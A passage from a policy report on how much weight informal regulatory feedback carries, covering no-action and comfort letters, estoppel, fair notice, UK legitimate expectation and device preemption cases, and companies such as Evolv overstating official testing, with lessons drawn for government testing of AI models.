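By 2020 the department had new leaders with different views on patents. Delrahim had argued for years that antitrust enforcers worried too much about hold-up by patent owners and too little about hold-out, in which manufacturers use an invention and put off paying for it. Less than a fifth of the 2020 letter deals with the misreading. Most of the rest argues that Hesse's analysis was wrong or out of date, and encourages the IEEE to consider changing its policy. The Justice Department's press release gave both the misreading and the objections to Hesse's analysis as reasons for the letter.

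White & Case reports that many people saw the correction as part of an effort to ease restraints on patent owners. The division had never supplemented a business review letter before. Kallay disagrees, and points out that both Democrats and Republicans were concerned about the policy. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wrote to the department about it before the 2015 letter came out, and in 2019 he and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, complained that people were misrepresenting the letter abroad. Kallay was then a head of antitrust at Ericsson, which has gone to court over patents of this kind, and so had an interest in defending the correction, but the dates support the defence.

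Both explanations are probably true. People did misread the letter, and Hesse had objected to this under the previous administration. But Delrahim did not announce any plan to sue the IEEE, so the department's answer to the original question stayed the same. He replaced the reasoning that accompanied it. If that reasoning had not mattered, the department could have corrected only other people's descriptions of the letter. By replacing it, Delrahim in effect agreed with the people who had overread the letter that its analysis mattered.

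In April 2021, seven months after issuing the correction, the department under the Biden administration moved it to the "competition advocacy" section of its website and removed a watermark from the 2015 letter (statement carried in MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy*, 2021). Richard Powers, the division's acting head, called this "a return to previous practice". White & Case concluded that lawyers could once again cite the 2015 letter as persuasive authority. By September 2026, the department's copy of the 2015 letter carried a notice that it "has been supplemented", pointing readers to the 2020 correction. It is unclear when or why the notice appeared.

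Lawyers who spoke to Perlman (2021) for *Does DOJ's Rebranding Of Patent Policy Letter Hint At More?* disagreed about what the department should have done. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, thought it would be bad if each new head of the division withdrew letters they disliked. Kayvan Noroozi, whose work Delrahim had cited, thought the department had no obvious way to respond when people misinterpret an old letter. Both concerns are reasonable, since companies need to know that a letter will still hold after an election, but an agency that can never revise its letters can't stop others from treating its old views as current.

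Kallay advises refusing letters about untested practices and using clearer disclaimers in the rest. The department had already begun writing such disclaimers. In a 2019 letter to a mobile phone industry group, it warned readers not to conclude that it "endorses any specific process". This wording is plainer than Hesse's but means much the same, and Hesse's disclaimer was on the first page. Refusing to write would work better, but it would deprive companies of advice on new practices, where they are least able to predict what the agency will do, and almost everything an AI safety institute looks at is new.

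### Upstart and the model that kept changing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, had a different problem with the lending company Upstart. Upstart supplies banks with software, which it markets as artificial intelligence, that assesses loan applicants and helps set the price of their loans. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, but a model can disadvantage a group even if its data doesn't record who belongs to it. For instance, if the model uses postcodes and people of different races live in different areas, race may indirectly affect the result.

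A lender with an unusual model therefore runs a legal risk that is hard to judge in advance. A no-action letter removed much of that risk for Upstart. When the CFPB announced the letter's end, it described the letter as "immunizing" the company from fair lending charges over its algorithm while it was in force. The letter may also have helped Upstart win over cautious banks, although that is a guess. The CFPB granted a first letter in September 2017 and a second in November 2020. In 2021, Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans, worth $11.8 billion.

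The second letter required Upstart to tell the bureau about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add many new variables. The bureau wanted enough time to examine them. Rather than wait, Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter, and the bureau did.

The bureau did not accuse Upstart of presenting the letter as an endorsement, but its own announcement blurred the difference between a promise not to act and an approval. In it, the bureau referred to a "list of approved" letters and said that Upstart could now change its model without "CFPB review and approval". Yet according to the same announcement, Upstart had been required to give notice of changes, not to get them approved. A bank or borrower who read the announcement could reasonably have concluded that the bureau had approved every earlier version of the model.

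The bureau announced no finding that the model was unfair, either before or after the new variables, so it would be just as wrong to read the end of the letter as a condemnation. Upstart gave up its protection and was legally an ordinary lender again. The bureau could again bring charges but no longer received advance notice of changes, so it is hard to say whether borrowers ended up better protected.

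Delay would also have had a downside. At the 2021 rate, Upstart's partner banks were making about 3,600 loans a day, or more than 200,000 in two months. If the new variables made the model more accurate, a two-month review would have left that many decisions to a less accurate model. If they made it discriminate, the review would have protected a similar number of applicants. Nobody could know which was true without doing the review.

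The basic difficulty with a letter about a changing model is that the model can change faster than the regulator can study it. Suppose a lender updates its model every month and the regulator needs two months to study an update. The lender falls behind its competitors if it waits, but if it goes ahead, the regulator is always studying a version the lender has already replaced, while the public associates the letter with the version in use.

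Limiting the duty to significant changes makes the work manageable, but the company is the first to decide what is significant. Twelve updates in a year, each too small to report, could together change who gets a loan as much as one large update. The regulator could instead write its letter about the company's method of testing for discrimination, and let the model change as long as the tests continue. That letter would last longer, but borrowers would learn even less from it about the model used to turn them down.

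AI developers change their models at least as readily as Upstart did, and AISI has less control over them than the bureau had over Upstart. Upstart had to report changes as a condition of its no-action letter, which gave it legal protection it wanted to keep. AISI offers no such protection, so it has none to withdraw if a developer releases a different version from the one AISI tested.

### Payactiv and the word "approval"

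Payactiv, a US company, lets employees collect wages they have already earned without waiting for payday. A worker who has earned $500 by the middle of the month might take $100 early, which Payactiv recovers from the next paycheck. It was unclear whether this counted as a loan. If it did, the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit, might apply.

In December 2020 the CFPB gave Payactiv temporary protection from liability under that act for certain products, provided that the company complied in good faith with the terms. This went further than a statement that the bureau did not plan to take action. The bureau called the document a "Sandbox Approval Order", a title that does not make clear that it approved the legal treatment of the products during a trial. If a company truthfully told employers that it held an approval order from the CFPB, many of them would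 believe that the bureau had judged its product good for their staff.

On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because of the company's public statements. It later described these as "wrongly suggesting a CFPB endorsement of its products". It did not quote them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Payactiv had invented an endorsement or merely repeated the order's title without explaining it. Either would have misled an employer choosing a provider, but the difference matters for judging the company.

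Eighteen days after the warning, Payactiv told the bureau it planned to change its fees. The order covered only the existing products, so new fees would have required an amendment. Payactiv instead asked the bureau to end the order, saying it wanted to make the changes quickly, and the bureau agreed. Like Upstart, Payactiv gave up official protection when it began to slow the company down. The bureau never had to decide whether the statements alone were reason enough to end the order.

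The bureau had a stronger remedy than the Justice Department had against the IEEE because it could take away legal protection, whereas Delrahim could only ask the IEEE to stop. But that threat works only while the company still wants the protection. The threat also came 18 months after the order, and ending the order did nothing to reach employers who had already seen the statements.

### Letters based on the company's own word

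In all these cases, officials had at least looked at the company's proposal. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began offering letters without having its staff examine the merits.

The change concerned shareholder proposals. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who meet certain conditions put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. The company may leave a proposal out on grounds listed in the rule, but must first notify the SEC and the shareholder. For decades companies usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter at the same time, and the staff considered the arguments before replying.

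On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026, citing a shortage of time and resources after a long government shutdown (Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8*, 2025). They would still consider requests arguing that a proposal was improper under state law. On other grounds, a company could get a letter if it gave an "unqualified representation" that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would then reply that, based solely on that representation, they would not object (Mondaq's *SEC Severely Curtails Its Review of 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Exclusions*).

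Such a letter contains no information about the proposal beyond the company's own claims. Someone who saw only the letter, and knew the SEC's earlier practice, might well think that officials had considered the case. *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), an objection sent to the SEC that January and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argued that the staff's review had benefited companies as well as shareholders.

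Companies made less use of their new freedom to drop unwelcome proposals than many observers had expected. *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that companies filed barely half as many exclusion notices as in 2025 and were reluctant to leave proposals out without the SEC's backing. By 15 April 2026 they had excluded 155 proposals, 21% fewer than the 197 excluded by the same date a year earlier (Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*). Shareholders had also filed about 20% fewer proposals, so the rate of exclusion had hardly changed.

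Counts for the whole season differ a little. Briggs, Ising and colleagues found in *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* that the share of proposals excluded rose slightly. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, cites a law firm's count in which 66% of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June, up from 59%. Both can be right, because shareholders also withdraw proposals, often after negotiating with the company, and fewer withdrawals would raise the share reaching a vote.

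Notices fell by about half while exclusions fell by only a fifth, so a company that filed a notice was more likely to exclude the proposal. Companies probably dropped weaker cases that they might once have sent to the staff to see what happened. Staff were also no longer turning companies down.

Hunter cites an adviser's count of six federal lawsuits by shareholders, five of which ended well for them. Six is a small number next to 155 exclusions, and shareholders presumably chose their strongest cases, so the results do not mean that most exclusions were unlawful. But the risk of a lawsuit affected many companies that were never sued, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Lawyers began to ask whether a no-objection letter was worth having if it did not deter shareholders from suing (JD Supra's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases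 Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*).

Companies and shareholders therefore seem to have understood that the new letters did not judge the merits. They had advantages that readers of the IEEE letter lacked. The SEC had announced that its staff would not examine the merits, most of those involved had lawyers, and the shareholder whose proposal was at stake received the company's notice and had a reason to challenge it. A hospital that reads about a government test in an AI company's brochure has none of these advantages.

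The short experiment ended on 14 August 2026, when the staff stopped answering requests of any kind, even with no-objection letters. A month later the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026)).

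## What is informal feedback worth in court?

The shareholders who sued over excluded proposals in 2026 could do so because a no-action letter from the SEC's staff does not bind a judge. Informal feedback has little formal force in other lawsuits too, but its value depends on who is suing whom. A company that followed a US agency's mistaken advice can rarely hold the agency to it. If a rival, shareholder or consumer group sues the company, the judge may find the agency's view persuasive but can reject it. If a product has injured someone, a light official review normally leaves the manufacturer open to a claim that full approval might have blocked.

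### When a company relies on mistaken advice

Between private parties, a rule called estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement. The person invoking the rule must have relied on the statement with good reason and be worse off as a result. For example, if an insurer's agent assures a farmer that a policy covers a certain field, the insurer may have to pay when the crop fails, even if the small print excludes that field.

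In 1945 some Idaho wheat farmers told the local committee acting for the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a US government insurer, that 400 of their 460 acres were spring wheat resown on land already planted with winter wheat. The committee told them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it that July, and the corporation refused to pay because a regulation published in February excluded resown land. In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled 5–4 for the government. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding their authority, even if the official doesn't know it.

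The farmers had never heard of the regulation. The majority held that this made no difference, because publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, counts as notice to everyone. Justice Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Register "would never get time to plant any crops". Lower courts have followed the ruling reluctantly. In *McFarlin v. Federal Crop Insurance Corporation* (1971), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against another farmer after trying hard to find a way around the precedent. The judges wrote that "something is wrong" when a citizen can recover for a fender dented by a postal truck but not for a loss like the farmer's.

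The next important case concerned a charity in Pennsylvania that provided nursing care at home. It asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments for the government, whether it could claim for wages that another federal grant already covered. Travelers' manager said yes, and confirmed this orally several times. The charity expanded from about 4,000 home visits in 1974 to more than 81,000 over the next three years, and the government then asked it to repay $71,480.

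The Supreme Court let the government recover the money in *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984, reproduced on FindLaw). The charity was not worse off in the legal sense, since it had lost only money it should never have received. Its reliance was also unreasonable, because it knew that Travelers passed questions on to the government and could not settle policy itself, and because it had nothing in writing. Justice Stevens explained that writing advice down makes its author think about it and lets other people check it.

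An AI developer would face similar objections if it treated a tester's comments as a legal ruling, because AISI's staff have no more power to settle legal questions than Travelers had. A remark on a call would be even harder to rely on.

Charles Richmond's case was more sympathetic. He was a former Navy welder with poor eyesight who received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. When he was offered overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office described a rule that Congress had changed four years earlier and gave him an outdated official form that stated the same old rule. He earned $19,936 that year, which was over the new limit, and lost six months of pension worth $3,993.

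In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond had been entitled to a pension until he followed an official's mistaken advice. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, even though part of the advice was in writing. It held that only Congress can authorize payments from the Treasury, so an official's mistake cannot create a right to one. The court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had ever reviewed. It did not rule out estoppel in cases that involve no public money, but in *Civil Resource Manual 209 Estoppel*, the Department of Justice said it knew of no Supreme Court decision that had upheld estoppel against the government in any circumstances.

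The court argued partly on practical grounds that if the government had to pay for bad advice, it would give less of it, and people who cannot afford lawyers would lose the most. This is plausible, and it applies to AI testing as well, since an institute that had to compensate developers for its mistakes would probably say very little. But the court offered little evidence for it, and its own opinion lists statutes in which Congress chose to protect people who rely on official advice. One of them covers employers who follow the Labor Department's interpretations of wage law, and the department has kept issuing opinion letters. That protection costs the Treasury nothing, though, because it shields employers from claims by their workers, who bear the cost of a mistake.

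### Fair notice

Courts are more willing to stop the government from punishing someone it has misled. Under the principle of fair notice, people must be able to find out that conduct is illegal before the state punishes them for it.

In August 1970 the Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation discharged waste into the Monongahela River four times without a permit. An 1899 law prohibited this, but the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had long interpreted it in published regulations as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The trial judge refused to hear evidence that the company had relied on those regulations, and the company received the maximum fine of $2,500 on each of four counts. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that the company should have been allowed to present this defence.

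The ruling did not acquit the company. A trial court still had to decide whether the company had relied on the regulations and whether that reliance was reasonable, given that the Supreme Court had already read the law more broadly in 1966. Two justices thought the 1966 decision made any such reliance unjustified.

Fair notice gives a company less than estoppel does. The Corps could enforce the broader reading from then on, and nobody had to pay the company anything. The company's position was also stronger because the Corps had addressed its regulations to the public. A company that can point only to a private conversation or an official's speech is in a weaker position, as the cryptocurrency company Ripple discovered.

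### The speech about Ether

In June 2018 William Hinman, the head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, gave a speech about when a digital token is a security. A company that sells securities must register them with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Hinman said that current sales of Ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, were not securities transactions. He thought its network had become so decentralized that buyers no longer depended on any one group to make their investment profitable. The published text included the usual notice that the views were his own and not necessarily the commission's.

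The commissioners had not voted on Ether, but many lawyers and investors thought the speech settled its status. Other token issuers began to argue that their own networks were "sufficiently decentralized", a phrase from the speech that does not appear in any securities statute.

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple for selling its token, XRP, without registration. Ripple argued that it had not had fair notice, and demanded the drafts and emails behind Hinman's speech as evidence of confusion inside the agency. The SEC said the speech expressed only Hinman's personal views, but it also said the drafts were confidential because they contained the agency's deliberations and its lawyers' advice. Magistrate Judge Sarah Netburn found these positions hard to reconcile and ordered the SEC to hand over the documents. They became public in June 2023, and included warnings from colleagues that parts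 of the speech could confuse people.

Ripple's long dispute over the documents did not win it the case, and Hinman's speech gave it no legal protection. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that the company had broken the law by selling about $728 million of XRP to institutions. She rejected the fair notice defence for those sales because the courts' own test for a security was clear enough. Ripple did win on its sales through public exchanges, because those buyers could not know whether their money was going to Ripple. Hinman's remarks had guided a market for years, but they were about a different token and did not decide either point.

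### When an agency withdraws its letter

A company may have a stronger case if the agency withdraws a letter it gave the company. In 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, wanted to run PredictIt, an online market where people bet small sums on political events. Such a market would normally have to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures trading. A CFTC division wrote that it would not recommend enforcement if the university ran the market on a non-profit basis and kept to limits that included $850 per trader and 5,000 traders per contract.

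In August 2022 the division withdrew the letter. It wrote that the university had broken the terms, without saying which, and that all trading positions should be closed by the following February. Traders, academics and the companies that operated the market sued, but the university did not.

In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit ruled two to one for the plaintiffs, who were challenging the CFTC's withdrawal of a no-action letter it had given a university. US administrative law defines a licence broadly enough to include any "form of permission", and the majority thought the letter fitted the definition because the university had requested it to get permission before spending money. An agency that withdraws a licence has to give reasons and take account of people who have relied on it. The CFTC gave no reasons at first, and explained its decision only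 after the judges had heard the case.

The CFTC pointed to its own regulation, under which a no-action letter binds only the division that issues it and only the recipient may rely on it. The majority reasoned that if the recipient "may rely" on the letter, it must have some legal effect. The traders could sue because anyone harmed by an agency's action may do so, whatever the agency's regulations provide.

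The ruling is an outlier. Judge Ho, who voted with the majority, acknowledged that it conflicted with other appeals courts' decisions and wrote that he knew of no earlier ruling like it. Judge Graves dissented, arguing that the letter had never determined anyone's rights. The court was also deciding only whether to protect the market while the case continued. The case ended in July 2025 as part of a deal with the CFTC. PredictIt (2025) announced that a final judgment had declared the earlier attempts to close the market invalid, and that the agency had amended its letter. The new terms removed the limit of 5,000 traders, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*. That September, the CFTC granted the market's operator actual licences for an exchange and a clearinghouse, according to Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated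 Exchange* (2025).

Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* considers what the decision could mean for the SEC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies that issue such letters. The decision protects recipients less than it may seem to, because an agency can still withdraw a letter if it properly explains why. But the extra work of explaining may lead agencies to write fewer letters, as the CFTC warned. The majority answered that giving reasons is part of what makes an agency's decisions legitimate.

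*Clarke* is unlikely to help a developer that has only a test result, because AISI neither permits nor forbids a release. It might help a company in OpenAI's position in the summer of 2026 if the US government said it could launch a model and then changed its mind without explanation. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Fifth Circuit set aside a similar argument from the CFTC and considered what the letter did in practice. This is only inference, and a court might well be more cautious if the government cited national security.

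### The English rule

English courts are more willing to hold a public body to an assurance, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. If the body has told someone that it will or will not do something, and the person has reasonably relied on this, it should keep to it unless it has good reason not to. *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd*, a note by the law firm RPC on a tax case that the taxpayer lost, sets out the principle in roughly these terms.

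The conditions come mainly from *ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), in which financial firms complained that the tax authority had gone back on its view of certain bonds. They lost too. Lord Justice Bingham held that an assurance counts only if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Maugham, in *What can you legitimately expect*, stresses that the court reads the statement as an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" would. The person who asks for a ruling must also disclose everything relevant. Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) repeats the phrase "all his cards face up on the table" for this requirement.

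Both sides therefore have duties. In his dissent about the Idaho farmers, Jackson complained that American law made fair dealing a one-way street, with all the obligations on the citizen. In a passage quoted in *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*, Bingham made the opposite point, that fairness "is not a one-way street" because the authority is entitled to open dealing as much as the citizen is.

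The duty to disclose gives the authority grounds to withdraw an assurance if the organization left something out. In a later case summarized by Casemine, the tax authority defended its withdrawal of a ruling by listing what the organization had omitted from its letter, including its power to veto expert witnesses and control lawyers. It can also matter which official gave the assurance. In *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, a 1994 case, a local tax inspector had cleared an investment scheme even though head office had written that local assurances would not be binding. Head office revoked the clearance, and the House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed it to do so. Lord Griffiths said the inspector had made "a bad mistake", but also that the scheme was plainly tax avoidance.

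The Idaho farmers would have had a better argument in England because they had told the committee about the resown land and received a clear answer, though the committee's lack of authority might still have defeated them. An AI developer would struggle to use AISI's feedback this way, because AISI's disclaimers would make it hard for a judge to find an unqualified assurance in it. A developer that gave AISI one version of a model and released another would also not have given AISI all the relevant facts.

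### When someone else sues the company

In 1991 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced that it would stop employing gay people, and fired several. It dropped the policy after protests but did not rehire the workers. New York City's employee pension fund, a shareholder, proposed a shareholder vote on banning such discrimination. The SEC's staff wrote that they would not recommend action against the company if it left the proposal out. They added that from then on they would treat proposals about general employment policy as ordinary business, which companies may exclude. The commissioners upheld the letter.

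The fund and two other investors sued the SEC for changing its rules without consulting the public. In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995), the Second Circuit ruled for the SEC because the letter did not bind the agency, the companies or the courts, and so was not the kind of rule that requires consultation. Cracker Barrel was still at risk, because the fund could sue the company directly and a judge could find that it had broken the rules despite the letter. A district court had ruled this way against another company in 1986.

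The Second Circuit added that judges would treat a letter as persuasive, and observed that they had almost always analysed the issues themselves, even when they agreed with the staff. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, however, found that many courts deferred to the letters automatically, as though the full commission had adopted them. The difference may be partly because Nagy was writing about securities law in general, while the Second Circuit had shareholder proposals in mind. If Nagy is right, judges can read too much into informal statements, much as investors and journalists do.

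European competition law reached a similar formal position. Until 2004, companies could notify agreements to the European Commission and ask it to confirm that they were lawful. The Commission received far more notifications than it could decide, so its officials often sent the company a "comfort letter" saying they saw no need to act and were closing the file. In 1980 the European Court of Justice considered the effect of these letters in a dispute between Lancôme and Dutch shops that sold its products without belonging to its network of approved retailers. The shops argued that the network was illegal. The court held that the Dutch judges could take Lancôme's comfort letter into account but were not bound by it.

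How far a letter can persuade a judge depends on the quality of the work behind it. The no-objection letters that the SEC's staff sent in 2025 and 2026 relied solely on what the company told them, so they gave a judge no official analysis to weigh. A detailed report from AISI might be persuasive about how a model behaved in the tests, but not about whether the company complied with the law, which AISI doesn't examine.

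### Meta and the Irish regulator

A German case from May 2025 shows how this can work with AI. In March 2024, Meta informed the Irish Data Protection Commission, the regulator responsible for it, that it wanted to train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. After the regulator and others raised concerns, Meta postponed the plan and told users that feedback from regulators was the reason. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models. After the opinion appeared in December, Meta submitted a revised plan, received further recommendations and made changes. The regulator then did not prohibit the training, but required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

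After more than a year of contact, the Irish regulator decided not to intervene for the time being. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training anyway, and lost. *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025), from the law firm Loschelder, noted that the court's provisional view matched the Irish regulator's assessment. Another law firm, Freshfields (2025), wrote that the court's reasoning was in line with both the Irish regulator and the European board.

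A court can agree with a regulator without deferring to it. The judgment, published by the losing association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes the Irish regulator's dealings with Meta in its account of the facts. But the judges applied the main legal tests themselves, asking whether Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, whether it needed the data, and whether the users' interests outweighed its own. They disagreed with Meta on one point, finding that people who had posted before 26 June 2024 could not have expected their posts to be used to train AI. They did cite the European board's opinion, which had accepted that training AI can be a legitimate interest.

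The Irish feedback may have helped Meta most by prompting changes. Meta's response to the recommendations included a right for users to object and steps to remove identifying details from the data, and the judges relied on both when they weighed the users' interests against Meta's. A developer that fixes a fault after a government test could benefit in the same way, because defending an improved product would help it more than saying that the government had seen the old one.

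Regulators also took different positions. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) cites press reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner was opening urgent proceedings to stop Meta from using German users' data for at least three months. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the commissioner accepted part of Meta's case at the court's hearing, including the use of posts from after mid-2024. If Meta had told its users only that "the regulator" was satisfied, they would not have known which regulator it meant.

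The ruling is also limited. The court decided the case 11 days after the association applied. It did only a summary review, in which Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. The decision is final for the urgent application, but the association could still bring a full case.

### When a product injures someone

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker, which failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed a defective wire and sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal law protected it from the suit. The US statute on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement.

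But the wire had reached the market through a procedure in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. These reviews took 20 hours on average. When the FDA cleared the wire in 1982, it warned Medtronic that it was not endorsing the wire's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the FDA had compared the wire with its predecessors and had never required any particular design.

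Charles Riegel sued the same company over a balloon catheter that burst in 1996 while a doctor was using it to widen one of Riegel's arteries. This device had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's full review for high-risk devices, which takes about 1,200 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), eight of the nine justices agreed that federal law blocked the claims. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

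The full review takes about 60 times as long, but the court's decision did not depend on the hours alone. The FDA may refuse premarket approval if it doubts that a device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as described in the application, and needs permission for changes that affect safety. In *Riegel*, these obligations were the federal requirements that a jury could not add to. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaking them.

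Both decisions interpret a statute about medical devices, so applying them to AI is an inference. On the same reasoning, a developer could not use a government test to block an injured user's claim, however long the test took. AISI and its American counterpart do not approve a model's design or require the developer to keep to it. In this respect an AISI test is more like the short FDA procedure, but it is weaker in one way, because a device that fails the short procedure cannot go on sale by that route. Congress could pass a law protecting developers of tested models, but voluntary testing alone does not protect them.

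The developer could still try to show the test result to a jury. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not proof, that a product was not defective. A government test result is weaker evidence because there is no standard for the model to comply with. It might show that the developer took the trouble to invite outside testers. The user's lawyers would probably read out AISI's disclaimers and ask whether the test covered the kind of failure that hurt their client.

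Feedback can also help the injured person's case. If the testers had warned the developer about the failure that later hurt someone, their report would show that the developer knew of it. Investors might use the same report to argue that the company had hidden a risk from them. A developer that plans to cite a government test in its defence has to expect the other side to ask for everything else the testers told it.

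Suing the testers would be even harder. The US statute that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate, as the Supreme Court noted in Richmond's case. In England, someone who gives careless advice can be liable, but usually only to a person they accepted responsibility towards. AISI's refusal to give any warranty would make it difficult to prove that it had accepted responsibility.

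The table sets out who can rely on what. The last two rows are inferences from the cases.

| Who wants to rely on it | What they have | What it is worth in court |
|---|---|---|
| A person seeking money from the US government | Mistaken official advice, even in writing | Nothing, unless a statute protects people who rely on it |
| A company facing punishment in the US | Published regulations that misled it | A possible defence, if it really relied on them and this was reasonable |
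| A company facing punishment in the US | An official's speech about someone else's product | Little; it did not save Ripple |
| The recipient of a US no-action letter, and people who depend on it | A letter that the agency withdraws | In the Fifth Circuit, a right to proper reasons; other appeals courts have treated such letters as having no legal effect |
| A taxpayer in England | A clear, unqualified assurance, given after full disclosure | Usually binding, unless the authority has good reason to go back on it |
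| A company sued by a shareholder, rival or consumer group | A no-action letter, a comfort letter or a regulator's decision not to intervene | Persuasive at most; the judge decides |
| A US device manufacturer sued by a patient | Clearance after a short FDA review | No bar to a claim about the design |
| A US device manufacturer sued by a patient | Full premarket approval | Blocks most claims, except those for breaking federal requirements |
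| An AI developer sued by an injured user | A government test result | Some evidence of care, if the test covered the harm in question |
| A buyer or user who wants to sue the testers | A government test result | Very little in the US or England |

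## How have technology companies turned official contact into a safety claim?

People who read a company's advertising usually know only the parts of government testers' feedback that the company has chosen to repeat. They can't demand the rest, as the other side in a lawsuit can. When Evolv, an American maker of weapons scanners, claimed official backing, journalists had to find out what the officials had done.

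### Evolv and the British test

Evolv's scanners use AI to tell concealed weapons from phones and keys, so people can enter a stadium, hospital or school without emptying their pockets. In 2022 the company told the BBC that the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a British government body, had tested the scanners. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny the testing, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

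In February 2024 Evolv went further, naming that body's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), in a press release as one of several testers that had found the scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". The BBC then found that NPSA does not do this kind of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

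NPSA had written a test method that others could use, the *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method*. It sets no minimum performance, so a product cannot pass or fail. Buyers use the results to decide whether a scanner suits their site. Even a scanner that missed most weapons could truthfully be described as tested using NPSA's method.

Evolv's original press release misstated who had tested the scanner. After talking to NPSA, Evolv changed the release "to better reflect the process taken". In the new version, published under the original date, Evolv (2024) said that a British company called Metrix NDT had "tested and validated" the scanner against NPSA's standards. Metrix told the BBC that it had run tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

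Two of Evolv's competitors have described the same method more carefully. In October 2025 the British company Thruvision announced NPSA's confirmation that Thruvision had followed the method and that its results were accurate. According to *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025), the announcement also said that the method is not pass/fail and that NPSA does not endorse products. Xtract One used nearly the same words, which suggests that NPSA supplies them. But Xtract One put them under a headline about its scanner's listing in NPSA's catalogue of security equipment, and a hurried buyer may read only the headline.

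NPSA describes itself as "not a test house", but it evaluates some products, and its website answers the question of how a company can get its product "NPSA approved". A buyer who had seen that phrase would have had no particular reason to doubt Evolv's original claim.

### A score of 2.84 out of 3

Evolv's American tests did take place, but the parties dispute how independent they were. In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the public University of Southern Mississippi, gave Evolv's scanner 2.84 out of 3. NCS4 is not a regulator, though it receives federal money and writes reports to help venues choose equipment. Evolv's chief executive told investors that the result was "further validation of our technological and market lead", and another executive called NCS4 "fully independent".

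IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the exercise. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the exercise, drafted the scoring criteria and went through at least 14 versions of the resulting report. Two people familiar with the costs said the fee was about $20,000.

The documents included a second, private report. In it, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, after missing them in about ten of 24 walkthroughs (42%). The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers". The public report left out the knife score and the recommendation.

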